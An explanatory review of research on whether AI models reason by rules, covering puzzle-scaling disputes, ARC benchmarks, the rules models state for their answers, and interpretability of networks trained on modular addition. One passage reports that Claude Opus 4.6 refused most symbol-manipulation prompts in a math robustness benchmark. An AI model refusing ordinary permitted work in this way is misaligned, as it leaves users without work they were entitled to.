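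The best-known dispute about longer problems began with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and taking people across a river.

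Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi, that size was around eight disks. As the puzzles approached this size, the models began to write less working, though most were far from their limit of 64,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed a general ability to solve such problems.

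Critics replied within weeks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which one of its authors says was mostly written by the AI model Claude Opus, argues that the experiment mistook a limit on how much the models could write for a limit on their reasoning. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes the objection about length. If the models had to repeat the full list of moves at each step, the output would grow with roughly the square of the number of moves. At five tokens per move, seven disks would take about 41,000 tokens and eight would take 163,000, so the models would reach their output limit at the point where they failed.

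But a list that gives each move once takes only about 1,300 tokens for eight disks. The objection therefore depends on how much the models had to repeat. It also requires an explanation of why most of them stopped well short of the limit, and the *Comment* suggests they predicted that a full answer wouldn't fit.

The critics were clearly right that the original experiment included unsolvable river puzzles, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms. In these puzzles, each actor has an agent, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With a boat that holds three, five pairs can cross but six can't. It is unfair to mark a model down for failing the unsolvable ones. However, Claude also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves, and it typically went wrong by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues thought larger versions of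 this puzzle might be rare on the web.

There is another explanation for the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, which is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of getting all the moves right is

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

With p = 0.99, this is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. Accuracy would collapse like this even if the model used the right method throughout. That would also explain why giving the model the method didn't help, since it would already be using it.

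*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea on a stack of ten disks by varying how many of the first moves the model had to write. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors build up. This makes it less likely that accuracy collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi because models failed to find the method. It doesn't explain why a model that could make a hundred correct moves with disks went wrong almost at once on the river puzzle.

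Even if the errors are random, they matter to anyone who needs the answer. A person making a thousand moves would check the position now and then, and following a long procedure reliably includes catching one's own mistakes.

### Defining a concept and using it

Another way to change a problem is to ask for a different use of the same knowledge. Suppose a model correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. A teacher who heard only this explanation would think the model understood the scheme, even if it then wrote a verse that didn't follow it.

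*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that models can answer "keystone" questions about a concept correctly without understanding it, and that this failure is common. The paper names the failure after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A person's right answer to a keystone question would be good evidence of understanding, because people misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways. A model may misunderstand in ways that no person does, so an exam that measures understanding in people may not measure it in models.

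This is a good reason not to rely on definitions. They are all over the web, so a model can learn to repeat them without learning much else. It is less clear that a model lacks a concept when it fails to apply it, since here too it can perform worse than its competence would allow. A model reads and writes chunks of letters rather than sounds, so it might know what an ABAB rhyme scheme is but be bad at finding rhymes. A fair test would check separately whether the model can rhyme.

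### Final answers and full proofs

In mathematics, a right answer can come from a good guess. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who tried only the first forty cases would probably guess that the formula always gives a prime. When a pattern like this does hold in every case, the guess gets full marks on a test of final answers, even though the guesser doesn't know why it is true. A proof has to cover every case, including the untried ones.

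Proofs are much harder to grade than final answers. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competition problems to avoid contamination, checks final answers with software but has two human experts grade each proof independently. Under a strict marking scheme in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a complete and rigorous solution earns 7 points, a sketchy one cannot earn 6, and restating the problem in another form generally earns nothing.

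In early 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested models on that year's USA Math Olympiad and warned them in the prompt that stating the result would not be enough. In October, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) wrote in *RefGrader* that the best models had gone from struggling with olympiad proofs to reportedly solving five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also found that models could reliably spot a wrong proof, even when the mistake was subtle, but were less good at deciding how much credit it deserved.

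A correct proof is stronger evidence than a correct answer, because a lucky guess or a pattern in the first few cases won't produce a proof. It still doesn't show what happened inside the model. But anyone with enough mathematics can check each step, so the result can be trusted whatever mechanism produced it.

### What still trips up newer models

The best models of 2026 lose little accuracy when researchers change only how a problem is presented. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, in 13 ways, including distorted text and visual encodings. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and a version of Qwen3, lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its score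 is weak evidence that it couldn't do the mathematics.

A larger gap remains in predicting what computer programs do. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 was right 99.1% of the time on the original inputs to 684 programs, but its accuracy fell by 19.5 points when the inputs changed. A model that followed each program step by step shouldn't need the original inputs. The drop could be due to contamination or to new inputs that are harder to trace. A small Qwen model lost only 0.3 points, but its accuracy on the original inputs was already just 12.5%.

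Models also sometimes answer a problem after a change has made it unanswerable. Golsefid altered some of the grade-school problems in this way. When essential information was missing, all four models flagged it at least 92% of the time. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged it 7% or 8% of the time and usually did the arithmetic anyway. Phi4-mini, the weakest of the four on ordinary problems, flagged it 47% of the time. The prompt told every model to return a number, which may have made them less likely to flag impossible premises, but the problems with missing information came with the same instruction.

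## Do models that match people on abstract puzzles use the intended rules?

One way to test whether a model has learned more than a familiar problem is to change the problem. Another is to write puzzles that each have a new rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. The best-known collection of such puzzles is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019.

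### A new rule in every puzzle

An ARC task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one extra grid. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The same rule turns the first grid in every pair into the second. In one task, the rule is to draw a blue outline around the grey cells. The solver has to apply the rule to the extra grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right.

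Chollet wanted to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* that programs often did well on older tests of abstract reasoning by picking up superficial regularities from large training sets. Chollet made this harder by giving each task its own rule. He also built the rules from ideas people seem to have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, to make comparisons between people and machines fair.

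A competition in 2024 offered $600,000 for a program that solved 85% of a private set of puzzles, and the best entry solved about 54%. OpenAI then let Chollet and his colleagues test an early version of its reasoning model o3 on a different set, where it scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. But all these scores count only correct answer grids, so they don't show which rules the solvers used.

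### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

Beger and colleagues therefore asked models to state the rule in words along with each answer. They tested three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks, with 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In the main tests, the models received each grid as rows of digits, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Nearly everyone tests models on ARC this way.

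On these text versions, o3 solved 77.1% of the tasks without tools and 75.6% when it could write and run Python programs. People solved 73%. Without tools, Gemini solved 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. Some of Claude's errors were only in the format, and accepting other formats would have raised its score to 72.5%.

The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule *intended* if it matched the idea behind the task, *unintended* if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and *incorrect* if it didn't fit the examples. When four of the researchers independently labelled the same 192 rules, each pair agreed on about 85% of the labels on average. The human rules came from an earlier study, which had collected rules only for correct answers.

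The table gives the results for models with Python. The last four columns are percentages of each solver's correct grids.

| Solver | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Gemini, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People, images | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |
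| o3, images | 29.2 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 0 |

With text input, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. So o3 both drew the right grid and stated the intended rule on only about 55% of the tasks, roughly 20 points below its score for correct grids alone.

### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one task, each grid contains several coloured objects, and the rule is to remove the highest and the lowest. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude, working from the digits without Python, gave essentially the same rule. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest objects, with ties in size broken by removing the object whose colour had the lower digit. This fitted the examples but gave a wrong answer on the test grid. The rule o3 gave, to remove every object of the smallest size,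 didn't even fit all the examples.

An invented version with three objects per grid shows how these rules can give different answers. Each object is listed by colour and number of cells, from top to bottom.

| Grid | Objects | Intended rule leaves | Gemini's rule leaves | o3's rule leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | green 4, blue 6, red 4 | blue | blue | blue |
| Example 2 | grey 4, blue 7, pink 5 | blue | blue | blue and pink |
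| Test | yellow 6, orange 4, red 5 | orange | yellow | yellow and red |

The first example fits all three rules, and the second excludes only o3's. Gemini's rule fails on the test because the middle object is now the smallest.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another task, the solver has to pick the middle colour from a row. The colours are coded as arbitrary digits, and Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colours and pick the one with the second-smallest digit. For a row coded 3, 5, 8, this correctly gives 5, but it also gives 5 for 5, 3, 8, where the middle colour is 3. Claude's grid for the actual task was correct, so a test of the grid alone would have given it full marks.

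Other unintended rules didn't depend on the digits. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude took the bottom shape to be the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. In a task about horizontal and vertical lines, the only plausible answers were a line along the top or a line down the right side, so a model that noticed this would be right about half the time without knowing the rule for choosing between them.

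### Right rule, wrong grid

On images the pattern reversed, and the models with Python stated the intended rule more often than they solved the task. The rates were 40.0% and 29.2% for o3, 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude, and 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini. Without Python, none of the three solved more than 7% of the tasks.

When given images, the models often seemed to understand the puzzle but got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Visual mistakes like these appeared in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. The models' scores on images therefore understated their competence, while o3's score on text overstated its competence.

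### Digits, pictures and unclear rules

One objection to comparing o3 with people is that o3 saw digits and people saw pictures, so people couldn't have used the order of the digits. Beger and colleagues concede that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they saw digits, which nobody had tested. They reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the digit version shows humanlike abstraction, and their evidence counts against that assumption.

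The difference between digits and pictures may not fully explain the unintended rules, either. When o3 worked from images, 30% of its correct answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. This is weak evidence, because o3 could use Python to turn the pictures back into numbers, and a misread picture can produce a strange rule.

Another problem is that the researchers couldn't classify 19% of the human rules, because people had written something unclear or hadn't given a rule. If all of these were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. If they had the same mix as the others, it would be about 9%. The lower figure seems more likely, since people who know a rule often fail to explain it clearly, but we can't tell from these data how large the gap between people and o3 is.

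A model may also state a different rule from the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked whether the stated rules described the grids that the models produced, right or wrong. For puzzles given as text, the rule matched the grid in 98% of o3's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to the answers. But a model could still find the grid in some other way and then describe it, and so could a person. Ruling that out for a model would take an experiment on its internal computation, like the one that altered a carry.

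A model's rule for a task can also change between attempts. The researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times on each model, without Python. The rules received the same label all three times for only 54% to 56% of the grids, but the overall proportions of labels were stable, so the totals are more informative than any single rule.

The deepest objection is that an unintended rule isn't a mistake if it fits all the examples. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, as quus illustrates, and nothing in the grids establishes that position matters more than size. Beger and colleagues agree that such rules aren't errors, but call them a mismatch with the abstractions people use.

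The published percentages imply that, on text, o3's grid was correct about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. This gap is partly true by definition, because the designers used the intended rule to decide which grids were correct. But it matters to anyone who expects a model to extend a pattern the way people would.

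### Mistakes that people share

People also pick up the wrong rule. Ahn and colleagues built CogARC, a set of 75 ARC problems, gave it to 260 people, and recorded every change they made to their grids. A supervised group of 40 solved about 90% of the problems within three attempts, and 220 people online solved about 80% of those they tried.

Many of the wrong answers were identical. In one problem, people had to complete a rotating pattern by adding a red segment. On the first attempt, 54 people got it right, but 71 gave one of three common wrong answers. In another problem, people had to turn every connected group of fewer than three same-coloured cells green. Those who made the common mistakes generally reached their wrong grids as directly as others reached the right one, which suggests that they were applying a definite rule rather than guessing. Ahn and colleagues inferred this from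 the drawings because they didn't analyse rules stated in words.

These results expose a gap in the ConceptARC comparison, which lacks the rules behind people's wrong answers. o3 gave an unintended rule that fitted the examples for 52% of its wrong answers on text. People may also do this when they answer wrongly, so the 7% figure for people probably understates how often they settle on an unintended rule.

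Tasks still seem to be hard for people and models for different reasons. In CogARC, problems with more complex rules were harder for people, but problems with larger grids weren't. The models in the ConceptARC study did particularly badly on tasks with complicated output grids. On tasks that involve removing stray cells and reproducing the rest of the picture, o3 got 47% right with text input, and people got 89%. On counting tasks, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 got 80% and people got 61%.

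### Having a model grade the rules

Sorting hundreds of rules by hand is slow, so Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to automate it in *A2RBench*, using puzzles made of lists, grids and three-dimensional blocks of symbols. Language models wrote the puzzles as programs, and GPT-5-mini sorted the correct answers into three groups: "surface fitting", where the model gets the answer without a valid general rule; "inferior rule", where the rule works but is needlessly complicated or specific; and "true generalization", where the model finds the simplest, most general rule.

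In their example, [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8], and the solver has to transform [5, 6]. The intended rule is "double each number." "Double the first number, then double the second" also gives [10, 12] but is too specific. The two rules agree on every pair of numbers and differ only on longer or shorter lists, so the grade depends on cases the puzzle doesn't include.

To test GPT-5-mini's grading, a computer science student labelled 90 correct answers without seeing the model's labels. The labels matched on 76 answers, compared with about 30 expected by chance. The human graders of ConceptARC agreed with one another about as often, although they used different categories. The result is promising but limited, because only one student checked the grading, and GPT-5-mini had also written some of the puzzles and was one of the models being graded.

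Ma and colleagues also required a program that reverses each transformation, and they claim that this guarantees a unique solution. Reversibility shows only that the rule doesn't turn two different inputs into the same output. The examples could still fit more than one rule, so a solver could find one of the others and receive no credit for its answer.

The paper reports that many correct answers came from surface fitting or inferior rules. The comparison with people depends heavily on their academic background. On 108 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.8%, while computer science PhD participants averaged 68.5%, computer science undergraduates 48.3% and other undergraduates 25.2%. The human scores call for some caution, because the paper gives two different scores for the PhD group on three-dimensional tasks, 69% and 23%.

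### ARC-AGI-2 and replacing the digits

Chollet and his colleagues have since renamed the original benchmark ARC-AGI-1 and released two harder successors. ARC-AGI-2 still uses coloured grids. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two of them solved it. People can therefore solve every task without special training, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%.

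Beger and colleagues ran a small test of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model newer than o3, on both benchmarks. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as "!" or "?", which leaves the puzzle unchanged. Over two runs on ARC-AGI-1, its scores fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, they fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. These scores are for medium effort on the public tasks, so they don't show how well the best current models do on ARC-AGI-2.

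The researchers suspect that GPT-5.2 had become too reliant on the digit format through training on ARC tasks. This fits its results on the newly written puzzles in A2RBench, where it lost only 4 points when the symbols changed. But Ma and colleagues' replacements included letters, which may be easier for a model to process than punctuation. In the same test, GPT-5 lost nearly 18 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost less than 2.

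### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with games. The player has to explore an unfamiliar game and work out its rules and goals without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what information the model keeps between moves.

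ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model keep notes that it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's own reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

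OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. Strands Agents reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%, though the higher figure comes from the harness's developers.

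The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them alike. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. But a model in that harness loses most of its reasoning after every move, which would probably hurt a person's score too, so a low score may partly reflect that loss rather than an inability to find the rules.

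Neither harness requires the model to state the rules it has found. Beger and colleagues didn't classify the rules of any model newer than the three from 2025, and for GPT-5.2 they measured only scores. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning of some newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but on their own puzzles rather than ARC. Neither study covers Astra or Opus 5, so it is still unclear whether the higher-scoring models of 2026 use more humanlike rules.

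## What do small networks trained on arithmetic compute?

A model's output can describe a rule that the model didn't use, so better evidence about its mechanism has to come from its weights. Researchers have studied weights most thoroughly in small networks trained on *modular addition*, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

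### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that small networks trained on tasks of this kind sometimes fit their training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, they could reach a perfect score on the new ones too. The paper called this "grokking", and it took longer when there were fewer training examples.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They chose a modulus of 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them. Each number had its own input unit, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. The network soon got every training sum right, and after about 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%.

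The published loss implies that the finished network made no mistakes on those sums. The loss for a sum is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. If the network answers wrongly, p is at most ½, so the loss for that sum is at least 0.69. But the average loss was 0.00000024, so the total over the roughly 8,900 held-out sums was only about 0.002.

### Addition on a circle

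The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. A number a goes to the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then adds the angles of a and b with the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of

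cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

and outputs the answer with the highest score. For the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. Every other answer scores less.

With a modulus of 7 and k = 1, we can do this by hand. Take 3 + 6, which is 9, or 2 after subtracting 7. Each step around the circle is about 51.4°, so 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. Together they make 462.9°, or one full turn plus 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The scores are:

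| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

If the network computes these cosines with errors of up to 0.18, the right answer still scores at least 0.82 and the others at most about 0.80, so the network still outputs 2. These approximate scores give the right answer for all 49 sums, because each sum has the same seven exact scores in a different order.

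With a modulus of 113, the numbers are much closer together on the circle. The right answer leads by only 1 − cos(2π/113), or 0.0015, so errors of 0.0008 could change the output. A different frequency doesn't help by itself, because it gives the same scores in another order.

Adding up the scores from several frequencies helps because the wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one differ from frequency to frequency. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both (0.994 and 0.96), so with two frequencies the right answer's lead is still small. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59. The lead is then 2.41, more than 1,500 times the lead from a single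 frequency.

### Evidence from waves and deletions

Nanda and colleagues first used Fourier analysis to break the network's weights into waves. A modulus of 113 allows 56 frequencies, and random weights would contain all of them. Only six had substantial strength in the weights that represent the input numbers, and the rest of the network used five of those.

The trigonometric identities were also visible inside the network. At frequency 14, for example, one combination of hidden units came to

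44.6 cos x cos y − 43.6 sin x sin y,

which is nearly 44 times cos(x + y). Fits like this explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the ten combinations the researchers examined. The network did part of the multiplication in its attention step, where it multiplies the information from each number by the share of attention that number gets. In two of its four attention units, both the share and the information were waves of the same frequency.

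To test whether the network used these patterns or they were a by-product of some other method, the researchers deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas of sines and cosines, and the accuracy didn't change.

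Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method, but with three or four frequencies each, and mostly different ones. Deleting these frequencies made the networks worse than guessing.

### Before the sudden improvement

After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues looked for them earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised its training sums, and deleting the five frequencies did little harm. Over the next 8,000 passes deleting them did more and more harm, which means the circular method was growing, though the loss on new sums hardly moved. That loss fell suddenly only afterwards, when the network lost its memorised answers.

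The researchers attribute this to *weight decay*, a part of training that constantly shrinks the weights. The circular method fits the data with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks didn't grok.

For thousands of passes, then, the score on new sums understated what the network had learned. Deleting everything but the five frequencies during this period improved its accuracy. But the researchers needed the finished network to identify those frequencies, so they couldn't have used this method to predict the network's later improvement.

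According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network mechanisms, Vikrant Varma and colleagues tested the idea that memorising and generalising compete in 2023. The idea correctly predicted that a network can lose its ability on new examples ("ungrokking") or gain only part of it ("semi-grokking"). Explaining why gradient descent finds the waves is harder, and theorists often start with simpler networks. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), for instance, develops its theory for a single hidden layer without attention.

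### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks with perfect scores add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59. They called the method above the "clock". When they fixed the attention to always weight both numbers equally, the network could no longer use attention to multiply, and it learned a method they called the "pizza".

The pizza method also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between a and b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the slice of the disc that contains the midpoint. With a modulus of p, an answer's score is

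|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. With a modulus of 7, the clock gives the right answer a lead of 0.38 for both 3 + 6 and 4 + 5. The pizza gives it a lead of 0.08 for 3 + 6 and 0.34 for 4 + 5. The pizza does worst when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the pizza can't distinguish these sums.

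When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some pairs come close. The network compensates for these near-opposites by using several circles. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only its main circle and 91.4% with three circles, while the full network got 100%.

The two methods give the same answers, but researchers can tell which one a network is using from the scores behind those answers. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Some other networks seemed to use a mix of the two methods. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles by their strict criterion, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did. Other networks reached perfect accuracy with the numbers arranged along lines or twisted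 curves, and the researchers left those methods for later study.

Another gap was how the hidden units get from the midpoint, whose angle is half that of the sum, to the full angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the units of a pizza network approximate an integral. If s is the angle of a + b and t the angle of c, then

∫ ReLU(cos(s/2 + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − t),

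with φ running over a full circle. Each hidden unit supplies one thin rectangle of the area under this curve, the way students estimate areas in calculus. The researchers confirmed their results in another 150 transformers.

More units improve the estimate. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network built from waves with random starting points gives the right modular sum with probability approaching 1 as the number of units grows. The waves for a and b have separate starting points in this network, which averages out the pizza algorithm's weakness on opposite numbers.

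*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. A wave of frequency 14 on a circle of 113 numbers repeats about every eight numbers, so it gives roughly the remainder after dividing by 8. Other frequencies give other rough remainders, and together these remainders identify the number.

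This doesn't really contradict Zhong and colleagues. Both methods combine rough remainders, but one multiplies and the other takes a midpoint, so whether they count as the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is a *group*, a collection in which any two elements combine into a third and every element can be undone. Another group, called S₅, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five cards. Doing two reorderings in a row is the same as doing a third, which a network can learn to predict from the first two. *Learning words in groups* (2025) reports that networks with enough hidden units learned every group tested, often by grokking.

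Researchers disagreed about how networks do this. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that a network represents each reordering as a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the matrices, and scores each possible answer by summing the diagonal of a matrix that compares that answer with the product. For a rotation, this sum is twice the cosine of the angle, so the method generalises the clock.

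In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each hidden unit detects whether the two reorderings combined have a certain property, such as moving the second card to fourth place. If they don't, the unit raises the scores of all the reorderings that also lack that property. With enough such units, the right answer gets the highest score.

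### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing explanations like these by using them to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure, without running the network on every input. The proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation lowers the guaranteed accuracy but doesn't make the guarantee false.

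One study used an explanation of how networks work to prove minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs takes about 140 trillion operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averages 99.9% across the networks. A proof based on part of the explanation took 34 million operations and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. A proof based on much more of it took 2 million operations and guaranteed at least 70%.

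The guarantee falls because each part of the network differs slightly from the explanation, and a short proof has to assume that these small errors combine in the worst possible way, though in practice they mostly don't. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a major obstacle for larger networks, because the assumed errors grow from one part of the network to the next.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to the dispute about groups. They built an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly and calculated how far the right answer leads in it. Then they calculated how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. (The argument about errors below 0.18 with a modulus of 7 works the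 same way.)

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, and all of them were perfectly accurate. Using the explanation by Stander and colleagues, they could prove only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%. The explanation by Chughtai and colleagues didn't cover how the ReLU units multiply matrices, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from it either.

Their own explanation combines the two earlier descriptions. Each hidden unit fits both, but neither describes how the units work together. The reorderings of five cards also rearrange five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the network needs a unit for each of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of points. This explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix more often than another of the same size, which had been a puzzle in the earlier work. The less common kind involves at least ten points and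 so needs 100 units.

The combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half or more of the others. Many of these networks differed from the explanation, for example by lacking units for some of the pairs. But a guarantee of 0% doesn't prove an explanation wrong, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs may have given too low a guarantee for the earlier explanation.

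The proofs are useful for judging explanations of these networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them because this method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. Proofs aren't needed to check whether the networks themselves are accurate, since trying every input took only 2.2 seconds.

### Which tests for having a rule do they pass?

The network that adds modulo 113 passes the first two of the four tests for a rule, because its outputs are right on the usual inputs and across its whole domain of 12,769 sums. It therefore also passes the third, which requires the output to change correctly when the input does. A lookup table could pass all three, but it would have to contain every sum, and this network was trained on only 30% of them. The network stores the positions of 113 numbers on each of five circles, rather than 12,769 answers. A reasonable training set can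 cover those positions, so the network also meets Hu and colleagues' criterion for reasoning by rule.

The fourth test is to find and alter an internal variable, which here is the angle of a + b. The deletions and replacements show that the network depends on the five frequencies that carry this angle. This evidence is strong but incomplete. A more direct test would be to copy the angle from one sum into another and check whether the answer changes to match, but Nanda and colleagues don't describe such an experiment.

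Stander and colleagues supported their explanation by altering parts of their networks. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that the explanation couldn't fit, and the results also appeared to support it. An experiment can therefore come out as an explanation predicts even when the explanation is wrong, so it helps to work out in advance what a rival explanation would predict.

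Passing these tests also doesn't mean that a network uses the rule people would expect. Suppose someone trained a network to add with a modulus of 199 and it learned the clock method perfectly. Without carrying digits, it would get every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 right, because none of those sums is above 198. But its answer to 150 + 100 would be 51 instead of 250.

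## Do large language models add numbers by a rule?

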